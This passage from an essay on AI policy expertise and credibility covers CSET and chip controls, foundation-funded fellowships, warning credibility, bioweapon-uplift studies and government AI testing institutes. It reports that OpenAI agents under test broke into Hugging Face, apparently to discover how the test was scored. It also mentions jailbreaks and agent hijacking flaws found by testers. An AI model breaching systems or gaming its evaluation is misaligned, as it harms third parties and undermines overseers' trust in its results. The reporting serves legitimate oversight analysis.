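Other things besides the study also changed in November. Senators had narrowed the plan so that the money could only help disarm the Soviet Union, and they now presented it as national security rather than foreign aid. Lugar brought in Republicans. Russian visitors told senators that the Soviet Union was about to collapse. Most of the people who credit Carter's briefing took part in these events, and Nunn co-founded NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. They know what happened, but they have reasons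 to remember their own part in it favorably.

Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* claims that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. In this case, a few months could have determined whether nuclear material was guarded. The evidence supports this claim much better than the claim that the study created the programme.

### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

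Open Philanthropy is a grant-making foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It commissioned the Nunn–Lugar history to learn what foundations can achieve in politics. In 2019 it gave $55 million to set up CSET, the think tank that Flynn joined. CSET has become the best-known example of early AI policy work that proved valuable.

80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* gives the usual account, with CSET as the example. In 2019, when most policymakers weren't thinking about AI policy, CSET began to study export controls, data protection and cybersecurity. A few years later, when the government suddenly needed people who understood AI, CSET's researchers told Congress how useful controls on hardware might be, and its founding director became an adviser to the president on technology and national security.

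Several people moved from CSET to the White House. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, and Tarun Chhabra, a CSET fellow, joined in 2021, and Chhabra ran the National Security Council's technology staff. Saif Khan, who had written CSET papers recommending controls on chipmaking machines, joined later.

Such a network could form in two years partly because the people in it already had experience and most of their contacts. Matheny, for example, had directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, before he founded CSET. The grant gave these people a place to work on AI together, so the case doesn't show that money alone can build a network quickly.

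On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration announced broad controls on chip exports to China. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, from another Washington think tank, divides the rules into four parts:

- They stopped sales of the most powerful AI chips to anyone in China. A chip fell under the ban if it could do at least 300 trillion operations a second and also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.
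- They stopped chip factories anywhere in the world from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers if the factories relied on American software or machines.
- They restricted sales of American chip-making machines to China.
- They restricted sales of the parts China would need to build such machines itself.

The restrictions depended on one another. If the United States had only banned chip sales to China, Chinese companies would have bought Chinese chips instead, which would have helped a domestic industry grow. The other restrictions made it harder for that industry to design and manufacture chips.

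The rules came out less than two months before the release of ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday politics. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* credits the administration with "bureaucratic foresight". Officials then had to keep revising the rules. Nvidia soon designed two versions of its chips for China that exchanged data at 300 and 400 gigabytes a second, well below the rules' speed limit. In October 2023 the government dropped that limit, lowered the one on processing power and added a test of processing power relative to chip area. If the government had relied on outside consultants to write the original rules, it would have needed them again within a year.

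It is well documented that CSET studied export controls before most people in Washington cared about AI, that its researchers testified about them, and that some of its staff then took White House jobs dealing with technology. The rules resemble what some of those researchers had recommended, but the claim that CSET made them come earlier or improved them is only an inference. Matheny left the White House to lead RAND in July 2022, three months before the rules were announced, so he could have influenced the preparation but not the final decisions. Better evidence would be a draft that passed from a CSET researcher to an official, or an unusual detail of the rules that first appeared in a CSET paper. A general idea found in both CSET's work and the rules is much weaker evidence, because many people had the same idea.

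### What would have happened anyway

The value of a network depends on what would have happened without it. On chip controls, plenty of other people were pushing in the same direction. In 2015, the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. The centres bought them through shell companies instead, and this failure became an argument for a ban that covered all of China. The Trump administration had used control over American software and machines to cut off Huawei's chip designers, and the 2022 rules used a very similar method. CSIS also reports that Congress and the White House were frustrated by how slowly the government was blacklisting Chinese companies.

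The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended tighter controls on chip-making machines in March 2021. Matheny was one of the commissioners, so the recommendation can't be counted as independent support. People in Washington sit on each other's panels and read each other's drafts, so an outsider can't tell what would have happened without a particular group.

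Suppose there was an 80% chance that the administration would have adopted nearly the same rules a year later without anyone from CSET. CSET would then deserve credit for one extra year of controls in those cases, and for the whole policy only in the other 20%. Nobody knows the real percentage, but any plausible guess makes CSET's contribution much smaller than full credit for the chip controls. The contribution could still be large if delaying Chinese AI by a year matters a lot.

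Selection makes the problem worse, because people write histories of networks that were ready when a crisis came, and hardly anyone writes about a group that spent ten years preparing for something that never happened. Suppose a foundation funds ten centres, each for a different technology, and only one of the technologies becomes urgent. A history of the successful centre will mention one budget, but the foundation had to pay for all ten because it could not know which would matter. A forum post shows how people use such histories. It recommends Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* to members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, because the arms control experts were "in many ways similar" to them, but the same is true of many groups of experts whom governments ignored.

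The sympathetic accounts are also less independent than they look. 80,000 Hours discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the name Open Philanthropy adopted in 2025. The same foundation commissioned the Nunn–Lugar report and funded CSET. This funding doesn't make the accounts false, and the Nunn–Lugar report is more cautious than Nunn's own version. 80,000 Hours warns that much research on AI governance may turn out to be useless. It adds that even after a government adopts a policy, people can seldom tell whether a particular piece of research made a difference or whether the policy was good.

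Ord has doubts about the chip controls on this last point. He thinks they "may well have backfired" if transformative AI arrives as late as 2035. By transformative AI, he means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the speed of scientific progress. Chinese companies that can't buy American chips have a strong reason to make their own, and by 2035 they would have had 13 years to get good at it. Ord says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the rules but was thinking about shorter timelines.

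Ord's own forecast suggests this is not a remote possibility. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. The restrictions on machines and parts might slow the Chinese industry for long enough to prove him wrong. If they don't, the people whose work in quiet years made the controls possible will have helped bring about a policy that weakened the American position at the most important time. A good network makes its members' bad ideas, as well as their good ones, more likely to become policy.

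### Fellowships and the charge of capture

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and places them in Washington. Politico presented this as part of a wider network, including CSET and RAND, that encouraged politicians to think about the long-term dangers of AI.

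Critics described the fellowships as a form of capture, in which officials come to serve a private interest instead of the public. They feared that the fellows would draw attention from existing harms of AI, such as discrimination, to disasters that might never happen. They also suspected that proposals to license the most capable models would protect the leading companies from competition. The funder had ties to companies that might benefit, since Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

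Horizon and its funder replied that the programme existed to give government expertise it lacked, not to promote a particular view. This reply has considerable merit. Congress pays its staff poorly compared with technology companies and has trouble hiring people who understand AI. Outside funding for such posts is also normal in Washington. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in government offices for fifty years, and TechCongress does the same for technologists. Members of Congress can also ignore a fellow's advice or ask another fellow.

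But the reply doesn't address the strongest part of the objection, which holds even if the funder gives no instructions and every fellow is honest and competent. A foundation that cares about catastrophic risk will tend to support programmes that attract people who care about it too. If those people become the main source of technical advice in several offices, legislators will hear too narrow a range of opinion and may mistake the fellows' agreement for independent confirmation.

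Nunn and Lugar also took advice from foundation-funded experts, and Carnegie had invited both of them onto its committee. Few people now call this capture. One difference is that Carnegie had no stake in an industry that stood to gain from the law. Another is that a second foundation, MacArthur, paid for some of the other meetings. The senators had also worked on nuclear weapons policy for years and could judge what Carter told them, whereas most legislators in 2023 could not judge the advice they received on AI.

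The dispute continued in December 2023, when Politico reported that RAND, by then led by Matheny and with more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND defended its independence. After the change of government in 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, voiced a similar suspicion when he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. By then Chhabra had left government and joined Anthropic.

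The fellowships have continued despite the criticism, and 80,000 Hours still recommends Horizon's alongside the older programmes. Politico established who paid whom, but it is much harder to find out whether any office would have chosen differently with a fellow from elsewhere. The critics face the same counterfactual problem as CSET's admirers. If Horizon's fellows had little effect on policy, they did not capture it and the funder got little for its money, but if they had a large effect, it matters a great deal that one foundation paid for so many of them. Having several funders with different aims would reduce the risk, as would disclosing who pays each adviser, so that an official who hears the same advice repeatedly can check whether it came from separate sources.

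## How credibility is earned and lost before it is needed

An official usually can't check an adviser's claims himself, and knowing who pays her doesn't tell him whether she is right. If she says a new AI model could help someone attack the power grid, he has no laboratory to test it in, and he may have to decide before anyone else can test it. So he judges the adviser instead. Credibility is the weight he gives her claims because of her record, competence and independence.

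An adviser's track record is the most direct evidence of her credibility, but only if someone wrote down her earlier claims and they were specific enough that they could have been proved wrong. An official can judge her competence by looking at her credentials, consulting other experts, or asking her a question he already knows the answer to, as Nunn and Lugar could with Ashton Carter. He can judge her independence by asking what she gains if he believes her.

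Officials also learn something from advice that goes against the adviser's interests. A lobbyist who always says what helps her client would say it whether or not it was true, so a minister learns little from her. If she admits that a bill would hardly hurt the client, he has more reason to believe her, because the admission weakens her case. But a statement that seems to go against the speaker's interests can also serve them. When an AI company warns that its own model is dangerous, some people consider the warning honest, while others see it as an advertisement for a powerful product or, like David Sacks, as an attempt to capture regulators.

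### Building trust and cashing it in

In *A Theory of Credibility*, the economist Joel Sobel (1985) modelled a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. The other person may be a friend, who wants the same outcome, or an enemy, who wants a different one. Both will claim to be friends, so only their actions can tell them apart. In Sobel's models, people become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information.

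An enemy can earn credibility too. If he lies at the first opportunity, he gains little and nobody listens to him again. He does better to tell the truth while the stakes are low and lie once they are high enough to justify losing his reputation. Sobel calls this "cashing in."

Ten accurate briefings on minor matters show an official that an adviser knows her subject, but they are weaker evidence of what she will do when a billion-dollar decision depends on her answer. Her record is better evidence of that if some of her earlier answers hurt her own side.

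People can work together for years without a binding contract because they expect to need each other's trust again. An adviser who will need an official's trust next year has a lot to lose by misleading him today. She has less to lose if she thinks the next decision is the last one that matters. Some people in AI policy expect a short period of rapid change to settle most of what they care about, and they would have less reason to protect their reputations once they believed it had begun.

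### The cost of a failed warning

Most advisers who give bad warnings are probably mistaken rather than dishonest. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that an adviser is reliable. A reliable adviser's flat warnings ("this will happen") come true 60% of the time, and an unreliable adviser's come true 10% of the time. The adviser gives a flat warning, and the predicted event doesn't happen.

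To see how far his trust should fall, imagine 200 advisers, half of them reliable, who each give one warning. Of the 100 reliable advisers, 40 turn out to be wrong, and so do 90 of the 100 unreliable ones. That makes 130 failed warnings, of which 40 came from reliable advisers, so the official should now put the chance that his adviser is reliable at 40/130, or 31%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the same answer:

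P(reliable | no event) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

Suppose instead that a reliable adviser says "20% likely", and that events she describes this way happen one time in five. The unreliable adviser's warnings still come true one time in ten. If nothing happens, the official's trust falls only to 47%, because even a reliable adviser's 20% warnings don't come true four times out of five.

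| What happens | Trust after flat warnings | Trust after "20% likely" |
|---|---|---|
| No event, once | 31% | 47% |
| No event, twice | 16% | 44% |
| The event, once | 86% | 67% |

The careful adviser gains less trust when the event does happen. She also cannot hedge forever, because ten "20% likely" warnings would cut the official's trust in her to 24% if none of the events happened.

Even a modest loss of trust can change a decision. At 50% trust, the official should expect a flat warning to come true 35% of the time, and after one failure he should expect 25%. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the chance of danger is above 30%. He would have acted on the first warning but will ignore the second, even though he still thinks there is almost a one-in-three chance that the adviser is reliable.

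The numbers are invented, and a real official would not know how often each kind of adviser is right. The example also treats warnings as independent, although two warnings based on the same wrong assumption are closer to one failure than two. An adviser who warns about catastrophes that have never happened cannot have a 60% success rate, so she has to earn trust with smaller predictions. By Sobel's reasoning, a dishonest adviser would get those right too.

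Real officials don't apply Bayes' rule. They may forget a failed warning within a month, or hold it against everyone in the field for years.

### False alarms in the field

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. The National Weather Service records them by county, so researchers can compare how people react to warnings in places with good and bad track records.

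Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used regression to estimate how false alarms affected deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, holding constant how strong each tornado was and how much warning people had. They measured false alarms by the false-alarm ratio, the share of an area's warnings that no tornado followed. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher.

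They also found that false alarms led to about as many casualties as longer advance warning prevented. This suggests that the Weather Service could not have saved lives simply by warning more often to miss fewer tornadoes. Many people who warn about rare disasters, however, assume that a false alarm does little harm compared with a missed catastrophe.

Simmons and Sutter inferred from the casualties that people had stopped responding, but they had no data on what anyone did. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 households by telephone, within weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, but they didn't seem to know that their county had a bad record. About 65% of those interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale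 of 10, although more than half of the warnings were false in most of the areas.

When asked what a false alarm was, 41% of respondents described a reasonable warning about something that then failed to happen, and 35% described a warning given without good cause. How people defined a false alarm did not predict whether they took shelter, so these results give an adviser no evidence that people forgive the reasonable kind. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about all these results, because the correlations were very weak and the response rate was only 11%.

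A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither their county's false-alarm ratio in official data nor its number of warnings predicted whether they took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to act. However, the average false-alarm ratio where respondents lived was about 87%, and about 30% of them lived in counties where every recent warning had been false. The survey therefore mostly compares bad records with worse ones, and it might miss an effect that appears when a good record turns bad.

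The tornado research suggests that false alarms can do harm, but how much remains unclear. People can also stop responding for other reasons, according to research from Ukraine. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from 17 million mobile devices to track how people moved after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. In the spring of 2022 people moved quickly to safety. By late summer they responded much less, even where the alerts had been more accurate. The response faded fastest among people who had recently spent a long time under alerts.

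Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that 8% to 15% of the civilian casualties in the later months could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. They found that the response was nearly twice as large on days when the government sent a special nationwide alert about Russian operations.

If an AI policy adviser sends a minister an alarming memo every week, the minister may stop reading them, even if they are all accurate. The adviser may do better to save her strongest language for the few warnings that need it.

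### When a precaution works

The Weather Service counts a false alarm when it predicts a tornado and none appears. This is reasonable because taking shelter doesn't stop a tornado. But a government that acts on a policy warning may prevent the event, and the adviser's warning then looks like a false alarm, even though the danger was real.

The year 2000 computer problem is an example. Engineers warned that many programs would fail when 99 became 00 because they stored only the last two digits of the year. Companies and governments spent years repairing the programs, and few serious failures followed. People still disagree about whether the repairs worked or the warnings were exaggerated. Sceptics point out that countries that did much less also had few problems, though these countries may have relied less on computers or used software that others had already repaired.

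In the worked example, suppose the official acts on the adviser's flat warning and his precaution stops half of the events that would otherwise have happened. A reliable adviser's warnings now come true only 30% of the time, and an unreliable adviser's 5%. If nothing happens, the official should lower his trust to 42%, rather than the 31% that would be right without the precaution. If the precaution works every time, he learns nothing about the adviser when no event follows, and his trust should stay at 50%. An official who forgets to account for his precaution will lose too much trust in an adviser whose advice worked.

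An adviser can partly protect her credibility by writing down beforehand what people should see if the danger is real and the precaution works. She might expect failed attempts, near misses, or harm in places that took no precaution. If none of these appear, officials have fair reason to doubt her.

### Early warnings about biological weapons

The claim that chatbots could help amateurs make biological weapons has attracted more attention from policymakers than most arguments for regulating AI. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described an MIT course in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens and given information about how to obtain them. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly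 identified a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, such models would make it accessible to many people, including those with little laboratory experience.

The exercise showed what chatbots would tell a novice, but not whether a novice could use the information in a laboratory, where much of the skill is manual and takes practice to learn.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the other 76 to use only the ordinary internet. Nobody taught the participants any biology or told them which materials to use. They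 worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), but chance could explain the difference. They also got further through the intermediate steps. They struggled more with choosing the right DNA fragments, because the models often gave them wrong sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

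So few people finished that the main result is compatible with quite different conclusions. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a completion rate with AI about a quarter of the rate without it to one 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range around that estimate also included no benefit.

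On computer-based work, novices gained much more. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices were not getting all the help available. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

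Both studies used models from about mid-2025. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for its newer Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic, which was judging its own product, wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning give them substantial help. It also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The claim about uplift concerns skilled groups with money, so it neither contradicts the laboratory trial nor confirms the warning about amateurs.

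The warnings of 2023 were right that chatbots would give novices expert-level information, but at least premature about what untrained people could do with it. An official who heard them as a flat prediction for the next two years could reasonably trust the people who gave them less, and Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, thinks safety advocates did lose credibility this way. If the official had instead heard "this could become possible as models improve", he would have less reason to feel misled, but he would also have had less reason to act in 2023.

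Soice and colleagues' conclusion is conditional and undated, so it is hard to grade. A better warning might have been that by mid-2025 a novice with a chatbot would complete a given laboratory procedure at least twice as often as one without. The trial could have tested that prediction. The observed rates suggest a smaller effect, though the interval is too wide to rule out a doubling.

Hong and colleagues also earned credibility by how they ran the trial. They registered their main measure in advance, so they could not switch to a more striking one after seeing the data. Among participants who attended nearly every session, those with AI did significantly better at growing cells (80% against 63%), and someone who wanted to alarm the public could have led with that result. Luca Righetti, one of the two senior authors, works at METR, which has no obvious interest in a result that weakens a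 popular argument for worrying about AI. If METR's staff report a larger effect from newer models, officials will have a reason to take it seriously.

### Forecasts remembered by a single year

The scenario *AI 2027* describes how an AI company could lose control of systems that improve themselves. Its readers included the US vice president, JD Vance. Because the title names a year, Ord worries about what people will conclude if that year passes without the events in the scenario happening.

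Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, had once thought there were even odds that AI would be able to do almost all remote jobs by 2027. By the time he and his colleagues wrote the scenario, his estimate had moved later, and 2027 had become an example of how things might go if AI advanced quickly. Many news outlets still reported it as a firm prediction. In his Forethought essay, Ord expects that some people will therefore dismiss Kokotajlo and his colleagues, and perhaps everyone who shares their concerns, when 2027 comes.

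Ord reproduces a later forecast by Kokotajlo for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years. Ord restates the forecast in American presidential terms, with a 28% chance that such AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Officials can understand this version without knowing any statistics, and they are much less likely to mistake it for a promise.

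A forecaster can lose most of her credibility with an official who remembers her forecast as more confident than it was. Suppose he thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right, one who gives a 27% chance of such AI by 2028 and a rival who gives 5%. If 2028 passes without it, the probability he assigns to the first being right should fall only from 50% to 43%. If he remembers her 27% as near-certainty, say 90%, it will fall to about 10%.

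Grading a scenario is harder than grading a probability, because a scenario contains many details and nobody expects all of them to come true. If a scenario has ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%. A fair grader would score the details one by one and measure how far events are behind schedule. If the developments arrive in roughly the right order but a year late, the scenario was still useful for deciding what to prepare for.

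The authors share the blame with careless readers, since they chose the title. But a report whose title described a broad probability distribution with a median around 2030 would probably not have reached the vice president. They gained attention at once and accepted a risk to their credibility later, which is sensible only if officials make the important decisions before the date passes. Ord thinks this is far from certain. He advises people to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if transformative AI takes a long time, because they would then need their credibility for many more years.

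### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had a strong incentive to play down what its agents had done, so outsiders had little reason to accept its word alone. OpenAI published a technical report in August. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published their own.

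METR examined how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. It concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, and less at stealing the answers. Many people would have dismissed this conclusion as an excuse if only OpenAI had reported it.

METR had built the necessary skills and reputation before anyone needed an investigation. It had spent years measuring what AI agents could do, so its staff knew how to study long records of agents' work. It had also published weaknesses in its own results, including that it had timed human experts on only a few of its longest tasks. A group founded after the attack would have had only a few weeks to hire people, learn the methods and persuade both OpenAI and the public to trust it.

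A commercial security firm could probably have traced the break-in instead, though fewer of them have experience interpreting an AI agent's reasoning. The investigation is good evidence that a reputation can gain outsiders access to a company when something goes wrong, but weaker evidence that those outsiders changed what OpenAI or any government did next.

METR's independence is also limited because, like the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, it has relied largely on companies to give it access. A company it criticises too harshly may refuse next time, but officials will stop believing it if it is too gentle. Officials can judge whether it is too gentle partly by looking for findings that a company would have preferred to keep quiet.

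## Public institutions built before they are needed

METR could study the agents' records after the Hugging Face attack because it already employed people who knew how to read them. Governments want the same ability, and since 2023 several have set up their own institutes to test AI models.

When an adviser changes jobs, most of her knowledge and contacts go with her. A public institution can keep some of what she built. Her successor can spend its budget, and because it is part of the government, companies can sign agreements with it instead of relying on her. Its staff can get security clearances and work on secret material. Newcomers learn from colleagues who stay. They also inherit routines, already tried on small cases, for receiving an unreleased model, testing it in the short time before launch, and deciding whom to tell about the results.

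Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, a few weeks after a new administration took office. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with the institute in 2024 were still in effect in May 2026, though on new terms.

### The UK AI Security Institute

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on the most capable AI models and gave it an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June. In November, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

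The AI Security Institute grew quickly, from just over 30 technical staff in one of its early notices to more than 100 now. It receives £66 million a year, more than the $55 million with which Open Philanthropy founded CSET, and has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have agreed to let it test their models before release, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*.

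The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its findings can reach people in power quickly. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI and previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. In Dafoe's terms, the government has put expertise and access in the same institution. But staff who came from AI companies can go back to them, and a public employer will struggle to match what those companies pay.

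In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute reported that models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2025, up from about one in ten around the start of 2024. Its testers also looked for universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that get a model to answer almost any dangerous question. They found one in every system they tested, but the search was taking longer. For two models released six months apart, the time they needed to get past the protections against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

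In the UK government's announcement of these results, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Leung calls them the most robust public evidence from any government body on how fast frontier AI is advancing. She was praising her own institute's work, but few other governments had published anything comparable.

The hacking figures may also be too low. In July 2026 the institute warned that a cyber test's result depends on how much computing power the testers let the model use (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A low-budget test may stop before the model finds a way in, while a criminal with more money might let it continue. The institute concluded that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". The reasoning is sound and helps explain why a small research group could not do the same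 work, although the conclusion also suits an organisation that wants a large budget.

### Which decisions the tests changed

Britain's AI Security Institute says that working closely with companies lets it support their safety decisions. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that British and American government testers had found several ways around its filters, and that one of these led the company to restructure the filters. OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that it had fixed some of them by changing the product.

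These accounts are specific, and a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own safeguards. But companies benefit from appearing willing to work with governments, and outsiders cannot see which reports they ignored. Both companies also employ their own testers and pay outside ones, so they would have found some of the weaknesses without the institute. Even so, the institute probably led them to make some products harder to misuse sooner than they otherwise would have.

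Neither company described cancelling a launch because of the tests. The accounts also don't connect any finding to a minister's decision, although informing ministers is the institute's main purpose. A minister might well have acted on a confidential briefing without the public knowing. To judge the institute fairly, a reviewer would need its reports to ministers and the decisions that followed, including cases in which the right decision was to do nothing.

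The institute also funds research outside government. In February 2026 it announced grants for 60 projects on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The grants came from a fund that had reached £27 million, including partners' contributions. The institute also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, so companies, universities and other governments can use it too. The tests and the grantees' results would still exist if ministers closed the institute.

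### The American institute after the change of government

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, whose scientists have long set standards for measurement. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the institute looked likely to disappear.

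In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new remit that stresses national security and competition with other countries. CAISI also became the federal government's main contact for companies that want their commercial AI systems tested.

Much of the old institute's work continued. The centre said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, a NIST statement of 5 May 2026, that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies often supply versions with fewer safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model can do. Staff from other agencies take part through a taskforce on national security testing that the Biden administration set up in 2024. The agreements also allow tests on classified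 systems, which a nonprofit could not run by itself.

The May statement announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The day before, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), news outlets had reported that the Trump administration was considering stricter oversight of AI, perhaps including requiring companies to get new models cleared before release. The administration had dropped the word "safety" a year earlier but had become interested in the subject again. It already had testers, a working relationship with two leading companies and a contract it could adapt for three more. Without them, it would have had to turn to the intelligence agencies or hire new staff, which would probably have taken months.

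CAISI's testing has also led to at least one repair. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the centre had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could combine them to take control of the systems the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

The American case shows that testing skills can remain useful when political priorities change. Measuring how well a model can hack involves the same work whether a government calls it safety or national security. Jess Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank on AI policy, similarly argues in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that governments focused mostly on economic growth can use a testing institute to spot useful technology early. Those worried about foreign threats can use it to understand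 them. She adds that these benefits have to be real, because advocates who invent them will lose their integrity.

But an institute that can serve several purposes is also easy to redirect. A future administration could ask CAISI to test foreign models but not American ones, or to help companies advertise that they have passed a government test. Its name and website might barely change, so outsiders would have to look at what it tests, how often it reports findings that companies dislike, and how many of its experienced staff have left.

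### Low political cost and limited power

Leicht's 2024 essay on the first two years of AI policy describes the safety institutes as the main success of the period. He argues that they built expertise and a good reputation, and achieved many of the aims of binding rules with almost none of the political opposition. Industry fights laws that would impose duties on it, but hardly anyone organises against a new office of engineers. When a crisis comes, a recommendation from an established government body will carry more weight than one from a campaign group. Leicht thinks advocates should have used more of their first opportunity to secure funding and protection for these institutes.

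Leicht wrote this two months before Vance's speech, and events have mostly supported him. The British institute had already survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government. The American one was renamed and lost its director but kept much of its work. Leicht had warned that its connection to a contested policy, Biden's executive order, made it vulnerable, but the institute outlasted the order.

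The European Union's AI Office, by comparison, has to enforce a law. The European Commission set it up in 2024, and its duties under the EU AI Act include supervising the companies that make general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and test models, and the Commission can fine companies that break the rules. Leicht observes that critics of the Act also blame the office. A company that expects a fine from the people who test its model has good reason to show them only what the law requires, while companies have volunteered much more to the British and American institutes.

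This comparison also exposes a weakness in Leicht's argument. Companies tolerate the two institutes largely because neither can stop them. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". If the British institute found a serious danger a week before a launch, it could tell the company and the prime minister, but it could not delay the launch on its own authority. Anyone who wanted the benefits of a binding rule would still have to pass one, and would then face the political opposition that the institute avoided by having so little power.

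Like METR, the institutes depend on the companies' goodwill, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. A company can give testers less time, withhold the version without safeguards, or refuse to renew its agreement. The American companies renegotiated their terms after the change of government, though NIST attributes this to the new administration's instructions and not to pressure from the companies. A law that guaranteed access would remove this problem while leaving decisions about release to others. It would be politically easier than a licensing system, but companies that now choose what to share would probably oppose it.

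Leicht's claim therefore holds for knowledge and reputation, but much less for control over what companies do. The institutes cost little by the standards of government. Complacency may be a bigger problem than the expense, if ministers cite an institute as proof that they have dealt with a danger when they have only set up a way to be informed about it.

### Prepared countries in the COVID-19 pandemic

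AI institutes are too few and too young to compare statistically. Public health allows such a comparison because COVID-19 tested countries around the world. In October 2019, a few months before the pandemic, NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security (GHS) Index. Working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, they used 140 questions to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to an outbreak. The average score was 40.2, and the United States ranked first with 83.5.

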